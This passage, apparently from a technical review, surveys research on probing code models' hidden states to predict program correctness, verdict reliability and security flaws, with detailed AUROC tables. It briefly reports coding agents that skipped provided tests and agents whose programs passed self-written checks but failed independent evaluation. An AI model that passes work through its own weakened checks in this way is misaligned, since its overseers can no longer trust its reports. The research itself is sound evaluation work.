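For program correctness, the comparison is between a probe and the probability of "Yes". The probe's lead is smaller on the two benchmarks and larger on the language datasets:

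| Model and dataset | Probability of "Yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.815 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.648 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3-Coder, three languages | 0.759 | 0.878 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 0.723 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 0.646 | 0.649 |
| gpt-oss, three languages | 0.696 | 0.859 |

These figures are pooled across problems, so a score that tracks problem difficulty does better on them. For choosing among Qwen3-Coder's candidates for the same problem, asking the model worked better than probing. The probability of "Yes" had a within-problem AUROC of 0.629, compared with 0.553 for the probe on the same judging pass and 0.620 for the probe at the last token of the code. For gpt-oss, the probe did much better, with 0.772 compared with at most 0.64 for the probability of "Yes".

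One-word verdicts may understate how well gpt-oss can review its code, because it normally reasons before it answers. When Campos and colleagues let it reason about 498 of its programs, its balanced accuracy rose from 62.4 to 67.8 percent, and the AUROC of its probability of "Yes" rose from 0.68 to 0.73. That AUROC is still far below the probe's 0.859 on the language datasets, although the two figures come from different sets of programs. Campos and colleagues tested only medium reasoning effort, and the model could not run code.

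### Labels for the probe but not for the prompt

All these comparisons give the probe an advantage unrelated to hidden states. Campos and colleagues trained their probe on 512 passing and 512 failing programs, so it could learn how often the model fails, on what kinds of problem, and whether the model's verdicts tend to be too lenient or too strict. The review prompt included no labelled examples. A probe may therefore outperform a prompt only because it was trained on labels.

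A fairer test would give the same labels to the probe and to the model's own review. Researchers could put solved examples in the prompt, or train a classifier on only the verdict and its probability. If the probe still won, the hidden states would have to contain information missing from those outputs. The Yes-or-No rule is a crude version of this baseline, and it removes nearly all of the probe's lead on verdict correctness for gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench.

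In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) used pass/fail labels to calibrate the output confidence of four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted curves that convert the average token probability into an estimated chance of passing. This made the estimates much more realistic but barely more informative. On MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, the best Brier skill score was 0.041, where 0 means no better than always predicting the benchmark's pass rate. For these models, labels alone did not make up for how little output confidence differs between passing and failing programs.

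Prompts can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability to judge code. In the four-way task on BigCodeBench, the probability of "True" gave 23.7 percent for both Mistral and CodeLlama on all ten test sets. This suggests that the answers barely depended on the programs, and a different wording might have done better. Ribeiro and Devanbu used prompt designs from earlier work without tuning them, but chose the probe's layer on validation data.

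The need for labels is a practical obstacle for developers rather than a flaw in the experiment. A team with a large test suite and thousands of past programs can easily train a probe, while a team starting on a new kind of project has no data to train one on but can still ask the model to review its code.

### Probes that follow the model's opinion

A probe trained on correct and incorrect programs might learn to detect whether the model would endorse a program instead of whether the program is correct. Suppose a model writes 50 correct and 50 incorrect programs, and later endorses 40 of the correct ones and 10 of the incorrect ones. A probe that detected only whether the model would endorse a program would have an AUROC of 0.8 for correctness. Despite this score, it would miss the same 10 errors that the model misses.

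Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested for this with maths problems and questions about films, using four models of up to 14 billion parameters. For each question, Lu took one right and one wrong answer from the same model and asked the model whether each was correct. After discarding answers on which the model was unsure, Lu had four groups:

- A: right answers that the model endorsed
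- B: right answers that it rejected
- C: wrong answers that it endorsed
- D: wrong answers that it rejected

A direction that tracks correctness should score group B (right answers that the model judged wrong) above group C (wrong answers that it endorsed), while a direction that tracks the model's judgement should do the reverse. Lu read the hidden states at the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it, and fitted a direction using only the labels right and wrong. When Lu fitted the direction on one subject and tested it on the other, it tended to score C above B in all eight combinations of model and subject, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874.

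Lu then separated the two influences. If μ is the average hidden state of a group, the directions are

w_judgement = ½ [ (μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D) ]

w_correct = ½ [ (μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D) ]

The formula for w_judgement compares endorsed with rejected answers, giving equal weight to right and wrong ones. The formula for w_correct compares right with wrong answers, giving equal weight to endorsed and rejected ones. w_judgement and w_correct add up to μ_A − μ_D, the direction researchers would find if they had only cases in which the model's judgement was accurate.

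On new questions from the same subject, w_judgement predicted the model's judgement of the B and C answers with an AUROC of 0.649 to 0.915. The direction meant to capture correctness ranked those answers the wrong way round in seven of eight cases. In the tests across subjects, the difference remained after adjusting for the length and probability of the answers.

The result is a serious warning, but none of the questions involved code. Lu also selected the cases in which the model was confidently wrong about its own answer, and these may be rare in ordinary use. The directions are differences between averages, and a probe trained by logistic regression might separate the two influences better.

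For code, the results of Campos and colleagues allow an indirect check of whether a probe detects only the model's opinion. If it did, it should predict program correctness no better than the probability of "Yes" does. For gpt-oss, the probe was much better, even between candidates for the same problem, so it must detect something that the verdict does not express. For Qwen3-Coder, the probe's advantage disappears when candidates for the same problem are compared, so there is no such evidence that it detects anything in the program beyond the model's opinion. A direct test would repeat Lu's experiment with programs that a model wrongly accepts and programs that it wrongly rejects. The models' verdicts have balanced accuracies of 57 to 74 percent, so there would be many programs of both kinds.

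### Confident failures

Output confidence is least useful when a model assigns high probability to the tokens of a faulty program. Rathnasuriya and Yang called this overconfident failure and examined how common it is on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests, CodeLlama gave its tokens an average probability of 0.962 in passing programs and 0.956 in failing ones. The other three models showed similarly small gaps.

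An average could hide a fault that affects only a few tokens, so Rathnasuriya and Yang also looked at the least probable tenth of each program's tokens. The gaps were larger on HumanEval+ (for example, 0.703 and 0.651 for CodeLlama), but the two groups still overlapped heavily.

The study then tested 17 measures of uncertainty taken during or after generation, including agreement among ten samples and the scores of a judge model that read the task and the program. The best measure for each combination of model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696, and no single measure was best for every combination. The judge's scores had AUROCs between 0.506 and 0.631. Probes in other studies have done better, but on different models and problems, so the figures are not directly comparable.

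On BigCodeBench, the signal was reversed for two models. Failing programs had a higher average token probability than passing ones for both CodeLlama (0.956 compared with 0.943) and Qwen (0.920 compared with 0.897). For both models, every program in the top tenth by confidence failed. At CodeLlama's overall pass rate of 6.5 percent, about seven of its 114 programs in that tenth would have passed.

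Qwen's failures on BigCodeBench may come from repetitive or malformed responses rather than subtle bugs. Qwen passed only 8.2 percent of the tasks, compared with OpenCoder's 23.8 percent, although the two models are close on the other benchmarks. Confidence also varied much more among its failing programs than among its passing ones, as it did for CodeLlama. A batch of repetitive or malformed responses would produce this pattern, because models repeat themselves with high confidence. A simple check of the output format would catch them without any measure of uncertainty.

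Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can also make it more confident in its incorrect code. Tuning raised the average token probability of OpenCoder's failing MBPP+ programs from 0.869 to 0.922, but the tuned model was no better at distinguishing them from passing ones (AUROC went from 0.52 to 0.51). Tuning also raised DeepSeek-Coder's confidence in its failing programs, but its AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57.

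Inviting the model to decline did not help either. Rathnasuriya and Yang told each model to write code only if it was more than 95 percent confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know". On the MBPP task about the difference of two squares, OpenCoder wrote a program that checks for a sum of two squares, the same mistake that three other models made in the study by Vu and colleagues. The other models that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested also tended to write code instead of declining, although their paper gives no count.

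Rathnasuriya and Yang measured the effective rank of each program's hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions over which the states of its tokens spread out. In many middle and later layers of CodeLlama and Qwen, effective rank was higher for programs that failed HumanEval+ than for those that passed. This suggests that hidden states may contain information about failure that the token probabilities do not. But longer programs have more token states to spread out, and harder problems tend to need longer programs, so length or difficulty could produce the same pattern. The paper presents the finding as exploratory and does not test whether effective rank can predict failure.

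### Review with reasoning and tests

A tool could have the model try again when it seems uncertain. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* with three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Their probe estimated from a model's hidden state how likely the model's repeated attempts were to behave differently from one another, a common sign of uncertainty. If the estimate was too high, the model wrote a new program, up to five attempts in total.

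This lowered the pass rate by 3 to 10 points on HumanEval for all three models, and on BigCodeBench for two of the three. The HumanEval test had only 31 problems, so each model solved one to three fewer. The pass rate probably fell because the first program used the model's most probable tokens and the later ones were random samples, so a false alarm often replaced a working program with a worse one.

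Repeating the process until a program passed its tests raised the pass rate by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval and 8 to 20 on BigCodeBench. These gains are weak evidence of the models' ability to correct themselves, because the process stopped at the first program that passed the test cases, so extra attempts could not lower the pass rate. The paper's strongest measure of uncertainty, P(True), has a similar problem because it is the share of sampled programs that pass the tests. Other papers use that name for the probability of the answer "True". Rakasi and colleagues asked for a stated confidence from 0 to 100, which correlated only weakly with the outcome.

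Evidence from execution does help a model judge code when researchers measure judgement separately. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives a model executable statements about what should be true at certain points in a program, and reports which of them the program violates. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the correlation between the model's verdicts and correctness rose from 0.236 to 0.307. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), models filter their candidate programs by predicting what each will output on the example tests. This raised performance by 2 to 8 points over standard solving, without running any code. Real execution still did better, and its advantage was larger for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than for CWM, which suggests that stronger models can replace more of the testing with reasoning.

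The strongest models may be much better reviewers than any that researchers have compared with probes. In Mahmud's study of hardware designs, 12 language models together missed only 5.6 percent of real faults, although a reviewer can achieve a low miss rate by raising many false alarms. A direct comparison is difficult because outside researchers cannot access the hidden states of most of the strongest models. The published results show that probes often beat quick verdicts from small and medium-sized open models, but not whether a probe would add anything to a careful review by a leading model that can run tests.

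A model that can run tests may still review its code poorly. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), agents built on Gemma and Qwen often rewrote their solutions without running the tests provided, and instead worked through sample inputs in their reasoning. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents whose programs passed the checks they had written themselves but failed the independent evaluation. A model that misunderstands a task can build the same misunderstanding into its tests, so its incorrect code passes them.

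## Transfer to new benchmarks and programming languages

Most of the probes described so far were trained and tested on different problems from the same benchmark. In practice, a probe can rarely be trained on the same kind of code it will check. Probes are most useful for code without tests, because a team with a thorough test suite can simply run the tests. But training a probe requires programs with known test results, so the training data has to come from other code. A deployed probe will therefore nearly always be subject to distribution shift, meaning that its training data differs from the code it checks.

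A probe's direction reflects every difference between passing and failing programs in its training data, and some of those differences may be absent or reversed in a new benchmark or language. For example, a long program might indicate a hard puzzle in LiveCodeBench but only several library calls in BigCodeBench. The most informative layer may also change. Even if the probe still ranks programs well, its probabilities may be wrong, because a probe trained on data where 80 percent of programs pass will overestimate the chance of passing where only 40 percent do.

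Wrong probabilities are the easiest of these problems to fix. Platt scaling replaces a raw score z with σ(a · z + c) and needs only enough labelled examples from the new setting to estimate a and c. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, trained probes to estimate which parts of a program need editing. Once they rescaled its probabilities, a probe trained only on code also showed some signs of detecting errors in ordinary prose. But rescaling with a positive a does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot correct a probe's ranking of programs.

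### Fitting a direction on another benchmark

Ribeiro and colleagues measured the loss in ranking with the task of picking the reference solution from four candidates. They fitted directions on the test benchmark itself, on MBPP+, and on a set of simple tasks written entirely by a language model. The table shows the percentage of correct picks, averaged over all models and probe designs. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

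| Fitting data | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 52 | 50 |
| MBPP+ | 35 | 43 |
| Model-written tasks | 22 | 42 |

On BigCodeBench, the fitting data accounts for 75 percent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 16 percent for the design of the probe and 9 percent for the choice of model. On HumanEval, the fitting data accounts for only 18 percent. This difference makes sense because HumanEval, like MBPP+, consists of short, self-contained functions, while BigCodeBench tasks call software libraries.

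For two models, probes sometimes did better on HumanEval when fitted on MBPP+ than when fitted on HumanEval itself. With the mean difference, the last token and neutral prompts, switching from HumanEval to MBPP+ data raised probe accuracy on HumanEval from 74.5 to 79.1 percent for Qwen and from 65.4 to 71.0 percent for OpenCoder, but lowered it from 64.6 to 55.1 percent for Mistral. HumanEval supplies only about 15 pairs for fitting, so a larger set of similar tasks may make up for the mismatch between benchmarks.

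The design that works best on familiar data can work poorly on new data. Within BigCodeBench, the best design used the mean difference, neutral prompts and an averaged read-out, and its accuracy was between 71 and 75 percent for Mistral, CodeLlama and OpenCoder. When the directions came from MBPP+ instead, its accuracy fell to between 36 and 41 percent. With prompts that ask about correctness, Mistral's accuracy fell much less, from 64.6 to 60.0 percent. The best design's large drop is consistent with the suspicion that its accuracy depended partly on the style of BigCodeBench's reference solutions, which other benchmarks may not share.

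Part of the accuracy lost in transfer comes from choosing the layer on data from the original benchmark. Mean-difference directions from MBPP+ averaged 35.2 percent accuracy on BigCodeBench, about 21 points below directions from BigCodeBench itself. The gap was 12 points when each set of directions used the layer that scored best on the test data. The directions therefore transfer better than the 35.2 percent average suggests, but a developer would need labelled programs from the new setting to find the best layer.

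Some of the individual results behind the 22 percent for model-written tasks are too low to be the fall to chance that Ribeiro and colleagues describe. One design picked the reference solution only 9.5 percent of the time for both Qwen and CodeLlama, so it was consistently ranking programs in the wrong order. This may be because the direction came to associate correctness with conventional, model-like code, since the models assign low probability to BigCodeBench's reference solutions.

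### Program correctness under shift

Campos and colleagues tested whether probes on Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b transfer to new programming languages and benchmarks. For languages, they trained a probe on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested it on another of the three, with no problem appearing in both training and test data. For benchmarks, they trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, or the reverse. In both cases they chose the layer without using data from the new language or benchmark.

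The table shows AUROC for predicting program correctness. "Confidence" is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when it judges its own program, and the probe reads the hidden state from that same pass.

| Model and test data | Confidence | Probe, familiar data | Probe, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, new language | 0.755 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.650 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
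| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.697 |
| gpt-oss, new language | 0.691 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.575 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.690 |

On a new benchmark or programming language, the probe loses most or all of the lead it has over confidence on familiar data. It is behind confidence in three rows and less than 0.01 ahead in two, and its 0.035 lead for Qwen3-Coder in a new language is not statistically significant. Confidence loses almost no performance because it has only one setting to adjust, a temperature.

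For Qwen3-Coder, changing the programming language lowered the score of LAT, the PCA-based method, less than the probe's. LAT fell from 0.807 to 0.799 and still scored significantly higher than confidence. For gpt-oss, LAT fell from 0.760 to 0.666.

Much of the information that transfers is about the problem, since a puzzle that is hard in Python is usually hard in Java too. A probe on Qwen3-Coder's last prompt token, before any code exists, scored 0.755 in a new language, compared with 0.795 for a probe on the last token of the code. When comparing candidates for the same problem, every method scored only 0.58 to 0.64 in a new language, for both models.

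Probes could also identify hard problems across benchmarks. Campos and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over several candidates to predict whether at least half of them would pass. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder's probe scored 0.906 when trained on that benchmark and 0.884 when trained on BigCodeBench.

Klassert tested transfer between the same two benchmarks with four models, using hidden states recorded while the code was being written rather than during a judging pass. For Qwen3-Coder, transfer lowered AUROC from 0.684 to 0.648 on BigCodeBench and from 0.903 to 0.824 on LiveCodeBench. For the other three models, AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.12 on BigCodeBench and by 0.11 to 0.13 on LiveCodeBench. These results are slightly optimistic because each is the best of six read-outs on the test data.

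Klassert's 0.824 is much better than the 0.697 in the table. The difference could be due to the read-out position or to Klassert's training set, which had several times as many programs. Even so, 0.824 is hardly better than the 0.815 that Campos and colleagues got by asking the model.

Prompt format can be part of the shift. Klassert also presented the BigCodeBench tasks in a format closer to LiveCodeBench's. Training on this version cut the loss on LiveCodeBench from 0.114 to 0.049 for Nemotron and from 0.113 to 0.039 for Olmo, but made little difference for Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS. Developers can control the format, so matching it is an easy way to reduce the shift.

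Changing only the type of library hurt performance much less. Klassert held out one of BigCodeBench's seven domains at a time, such as cryptography or networking, and tested the probe on it. The average change in AUROC was between −0.020 and +0.022, depending on the model. However, AUROC had less room to fall here because it was only 0.64 to 0.73 to begin with.

Huang, Ma and colleagues found that hidden states generally differed more between two datasets in the same programming language than between two languages in the same dataset. They examined the compressed hidden states used by PtTrust, their system for ranking risky lines, and measured how far the states for one set of programs would have to move to match those for another. The pattern held in all three models, except for Code Llama on a dataset where only the Java programs began with a class definition.

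This could help explain why a new benchmark can be harder for a probe than a new language. But only movement along the probe's direction changes its scores, so a small shift in that direction can affect them more than a large shift at right angles to it. In the table above, gpt-oss's probe lost more from a change of language than from a change of benchmark.

### Why verdict probes fail on a new benchmark

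Predictors of verdict correctness transfer less reliably. Campos and colleagues trained a verdict probe for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench and tested it on BigCodeBench, where its AUROC was 0.480, slightly worse than guessing. Training on BigCodeBench and testing on LiveCodeBench gave 0.516. For gpt-oss, the same two transfers gave 0.478 and 0.476.

One reason is that the more trustworthy answer changes with the benchmark. These percentages follow from the pass rates, acceptance rates and balanced accuracies that Campos and colleagues report for one data split:

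| Model and benchmark | Yes verdicts that are right | No verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 46% | 74% |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 89% | 27% |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 59% | 64% |

Trusting gpt-oss's Yes answers and distrusting its No answers works well on LiveCodeBench. On BigCodeBench, this rule would have an AUROC of about 0.47, close to the probe's 0.478. Qwen3-Coder's Yes and No answers are about equally reliable on LiveCodeBench, so for that model the rule explains less of the probe's failure to transfer.

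### Causal localisation

A possible remedy is to read only the part of the hidden state that determines the model's answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that a model that solves a task systematically should keep using the same internal variables when irrelevant details change. Features that only correlate with success may not remain informative after such changes.

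Counterfactual simulation, a method based on the variables that the model uses, did best in eight of ten tests with altered prompts, across five natural-language tasks. One of the tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign reduced an ordinary probe's AUROC from 0.955 to 0.627, but reduced that of counterfactual simulation only from 0.907 to 0.856.

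Campos and colleagues adapted the approach to code. They assumed that somewhere in the judging pass the hidden state contains a variable for the model's assessment of the program, and searched for it with a technique called Distributed Alignment Search (DAS):

1. Take two programs that the model judged correctly, a base b and a source s. They may be for different problems.
2. Run the model on both and record the hidden state h at the last prompt token of one layer.
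3. Replace part of the base's hidden state with the corresponding part of the source's. This is an interchange intervention.
4. Continue the base's run from the altered state through the remaining layers, and read off the verdict.
5. Adjust which part to replace, leaving the model itself unchanged, until the base's run gives the source's verdict.

The intervention in step 3 is

h_new = h(b) + R Rᵀ ( h(s) − h(b) )

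The six columns of R are directions in the space of hidden states, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Multiplying a hidden state by Rᵀ gives its six coordinates along these directions, and multiplying those coordinates by R turns them back into a full-length vector. The formula therefore swaps the six coordinates and preserves everything at right angles to the six directions.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and R has the single column (1, 0). If the base is (2, 5) and the source is (−3, 1), the new state is (−3, 5). In a real model, the relevant directions rarely line up with individual numbers in the hidden state, so DAS has to learn them. Campos and colleagues used up to 20,480 pairs for each layer, which took several hours of GPU time.

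They then used the six-dimensional subspace in two ways. Counterfactual simulation takes the program in question as the source and inserts its six coordinates into the runs of 16 fixed base programs. The score for verdict correctness is

score(s) = (1/16) Σ p_b(v)

where v is the model's verdict on s, and p_b(v) is the probability of that verdict in the altered run of base b. A high score means that the program's coordinates impose its verdict on the other runs consistently. To predict program correctness, Campos and colleagues average the probability of "Yes" instead.

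The value probe avoids the 16 extra runs by applying logistic regression directly to the six coordinates. For verdict correctness, it learns to tell Yes from No on programs where the model's verdict was right. Its score is |p − ½|, where p is the estimated probability of Yes, so estimates of 0.95 and 0.05 both score 0.45. For program correctness, it learns from all the training programs and uses p itself as the score.

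These are the AUROC scores for verdict correctness:

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 | 0.536 |
| Plain probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 | 0.691 |
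| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 | 0.646 |

In a new programming language, Qwen3-Coder's value probe scores 0.728, compared with 0.668 for the plain probe. Campos and colleagues report that its average lead over the best non-causal method for each pair of languages was 0.042 (±0.021). The gain comes mainly from identifying problems on which the model judges badly. When comparing candidates for the same problem, all three trained methods scored about 0.617. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative, and for Qwen3-Coder, neither causal method transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench.

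The scoring rule may explain part of the value probe's advantage. Because |p − ½| treats Yes and No alike, the probe cannot learn that one answer is more trustworthy, a pattern that may not hold on new data. But the choice of directions also matters. Campos and colleagues trained value probes with the same scoring rule on random six-dimensional subspaces, and these reached only 0.48 to 0.61 for Qwen3-Coder in new languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned subspace. Applying the same rule to the full hidden state would show whether restricting the probe to the learned subspace helps.

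A subspace can control the verdict without predicting whether the verdict is right. In layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss, swapping the six coordinates produced the intended verdict 91 to 95 percent of the time, but value probes in those layers scored 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages, no better than random subspaces. In layers 11 and 13, swapping produced the intended verdict only 54 to 64 percent of the time, but the value probes scored higher, at 0.56 to 0.68.

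A subspace can strongly affect a model's decision yet predict bugs poorly, because the model can be just as decisive when it accepts a faulty program as when it accepts a working one. Huang, Tao and colleagues similarly found that, in natural-language tasks, some early-layer features strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly. They suggest that the model computes such features easily whether or not its final answer is right. A developer therefore has to choose a subspace by how well it predicts held-out outcomes.

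Causal localisation did not significantly outperform the best other method at predicting program correctness when the programming language changed. Its clearest advantage over the plain probe was for Qwen3-Coder when trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, where the value probe scored 0.815 and the plain probe 0.697. But confidence also scored 0.815, so the value probe may have recovered little more information than the model's own answer already gives.

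### When output confidence is the better choice

The probability of "Yes" is the sensible default for deciding which programs to test in an unfamiliar language or kind of project. It requires no labels, and the plain probe did not significantly beat it after any of the shifts that Campos and colleagues report. Its performance varies by benchmark, though. For Qwen3-Coder, it scores 0.815 on LiveCodeBench and about 0.65 on BigCodeBench, regardless of the training data.

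Confidence is a poor predictor of whether a verdict is right, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.67. Trained methods work better in a new language, but none transfers reliably to a new benchmark. On a new benchmark, a developer deciding whether to trust a verdict would do better to run tests or collect new labels.

Another method without labels checks whether several attempts at a problem agree. EigenScore takes the hidden state at the end of each attempt and measures how spread out these states are, on the theory that a model is less likely to solve a problem when its attempts differ. Campos and colleagues used it to predict whether at least half of the attempts would pass. For Qwen3-Coder, its AUROC was 0.658 on BigCodeBench but 0.504 on LiveCodeBench. For gpt-oss, it was 0.518 on BigCodeBench and 0.660 on LiveCodeBench. Confidence was never significantly worse than EigenScore.

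A trained probe is the better choice once a team has enough labelled programs from its own setting to show that the probe beats confidence there. With 100 passing and 100 failing programs, each for a different problem, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.07. That sample is large enough to detect a probe that has stopped working, but too small to confirm a lead of 0.035 over confidence.

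## Predicting security vulnerabilities

A program with a security flaw usually works. Suppose a function unpacks an archive into a folder chosen by the user but never checks the file names inside the archive. It passes every test that uses an ordinary archive, but an attacker can supply one containing a file named ../../etc/passwd, where each pair of dots means "go up one folder", and the function will write that file outside the chosen folder. Security researchers call this flaw path traversal, and it is number 22 in the CWE catalogue.

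A probe trained on test results may be a poor detector of security flaws. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch et al., 2026) compared directions for security and correctness in the activations of five models. It derived the security direction from pairs of secure and insecure snippets, and the correctness direction from programs with subtle bugs inserted by hand. The two directions were almost at right angles in Llama 3.1 8B, with a cosine similarity of 0.02, and only weakly aligned in three code models (0.19 to 0.44). By contrast, security directions derived from Python, C++ and Java code had similarities of 0.58 to 0.95 with one another.

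### Where security labels come from

Researchers can't rely on ordinary tests to label code as secure or insecure. The easiest alternative is a static analyser, a tool that searches code for dangerous patterns without running it. Vu and colleagues labelled programs this way for AutoProbe. But these tools can make many mistakes. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) tested three of them on C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities and on the repaired versions of the same functions. Their accuracy was 51 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

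A second source is the history of real software. When developers fix a vulnerability, the old version of the function becomes the vulnerable example and the fixed version becomes the secure one. The two versions come from the same project and share most of their text, so a probe cannot tell them apart by recognising the project or the task. SVEN, PrimeVul and PatchEval are datasets of such pairs.

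These labels are also unreliable. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites an audit by Roland Croft and colleagues that found 20 to 71 percent of the labels in vulnerability datasets were inaccurate. It also cites a manual inspection that found many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. A probe cannot detect these vulnerabilities by reading the function alone.

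The most direct way to check code for a security flaw is to write a test for that flaw. In CWEval, a benchmark that covers 31 types of flaw in five programming languages, each task has one set of tests to check whether the program works and another to check whether it has a particular flaw.

### Probing the model that writes the code

Researchers can probe either the model writing the code or a second model that reviews it. A probe on the writing model can give a warning before the code exists, but it needs access to that model's hidden states. A probe on a reviewer can check code from any source, including people and closed models.

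*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, published in May 2026, probes the writing model. The study gave CWEval tasks to three open models. The table shows the percentage of programs that worked, followed by the percentage that both worked and were secure:

| Model | C | C++ | Go | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 70B | 15 / 10 | 41 / 19 | 40 / 14 | 49 / 26 | 76 / 40 |
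| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 62 / 33 | 71 / 52 | 63 / 39 | 61 / 44 | 88 / 56 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 50 / 22 | 54 / 22 | 37 / 16 | 65 / 39 | 83 / 39 |

All three models wrote working code most often in Python, but a large share of that code was insecure, including more than half of DeepSeek-Coder's working Python programs.

The researchers then changed the prompts one token at a time by replacing one character, replacing three characters, or swapping the whole token for a similar one. Six variants of each change gave 18 altered prompts per token position, or roughly 2,000 per task. The models always picked their most probable tokens, so almost every difference in the program came from the change to the prompt.

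DeepSeek-Coder's original program for the archive task checked that every file would stay inside the chosen folder. When "otherwise," in the prompt was changed to "otherwiseV", the program no longer included this check. Across all the tasks, such changes did more harm than good, and Qwen3-Coder was the least affected. At most positions in the prompt, only a few of the 18 versions changed the outcome, so the exact replacement mattered as well as its position.

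The probes used the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the resulting program would both work and be secure. The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and task where at least 10 percent of the altered prompts changed the outcome. They trained on 80 percent of the prompts and tested on the rest. The average AUROC was about 0.70 for each of the three models. The paper averages these scores over languages, so it does not show whether the signal varies by language.

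Task difficulty cannot explain this result, because each probe was trained and tested on versions of only one task. However, a random split could put some of the 18 versions of a damaged word in the training set and others in the test set. A probe might then learn that damage to a particular word usually leads to insecure code, which would not help with any other prompt. Keeping all versions of a word in the same set would test for this.

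The scores also varied with the type of flaw. The table shows some of the AUROCs, first for predicting programs that work and are secure, and then for predicting programs that work, whether or not they are secure:

| Type of flaw | Works and is secure | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 0.830 | 0.713 |
| SQL injection | 0.780 | 0.758 |
| Missing input validation | 0.710 | 0.723 |
| Average, input handling | 0.753 | 0.731 |
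| Broken encryption (AES) | 0.761 | 0.759 |
| Predictable salt | 0.698 | 0.710 |
| Weak encryption keys (DSA) | 0.584 | 0.611 |
| Average, secure defaults | 0.674 | 0.675 |

Input-handling flaws occur when a program passes untrusted text to something dangerous, such as a database query, without checking it. Secure-defaults flaws come from one unsafe choice, such as an outdated algorithm. The paper suggests that a model determines the structure of a function early, including whether it will contain a check, but picks an algorithm's name only when it reaches that point. The prompt's hidden state would then contain more information about missing checks than about unsafe choices.

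This explanation cannot account for the whole difference, because input-handling tasks also score higher in the right-hand column, where the label ignores security. A program that does not work counts as a failure in both columns, so a probe that detected only whether the program would work could do well in both. Command injection is the clearest case where security seems to matter, because the score is 0.12 higher when the label includes security. Training probes only on working programs would separate security from whether the program works.

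The paper concludes that input-handling flaws can be caught before generation, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.753 would be a poor filter. If the scores of good and bad outcomes follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 80 percent of the bad outcomes also flags about 45 percent of the good ones.

Unsafe choices might be easier to detect while the model is making them. Wendlinger and colleagues measured how closely the hidden state at each token of a program aligned with their security direction. In two versions of a function that stores passwords, the three best-aligned tokens were in the secure version, while tokens in the other version, which used the outdated MD5 algorithm, pointed strongly the opposite way. They conclude that models are often aware of flaws as they write them. This example is weak evidence, because MD5 is well known to be insecure and the direction may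 be reacting only to its name.

### Probing a model as a reviewer

In the reviewer set-up, a model reads a finished function that it usually did not write. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, tested this on SVEN with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. They trained a separate probe for each of nine CWEs on about 50 to 150 functions. The probes were 69 percent accurate on the smallest model and 82 percent on the largest. When prompted directly, with a description of the flaw and four worked examples, the same models were 40 to 51 percent accurate. The 40 percent figure is partly due to formatting, since the 14-billion-parameter model gave no usable answer about a quarter of the time.

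These probes were trained and tested on the same types of flaw. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, asked whether a probe would also work on types it had not been trained on. He trained one linear probe on each of five open models, using Python functions with four types of flaw: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. He then tested the probes on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from PatchEval that had none of those four labels. Developers had fixed 147 of these vulnerabilities by changing a single function.

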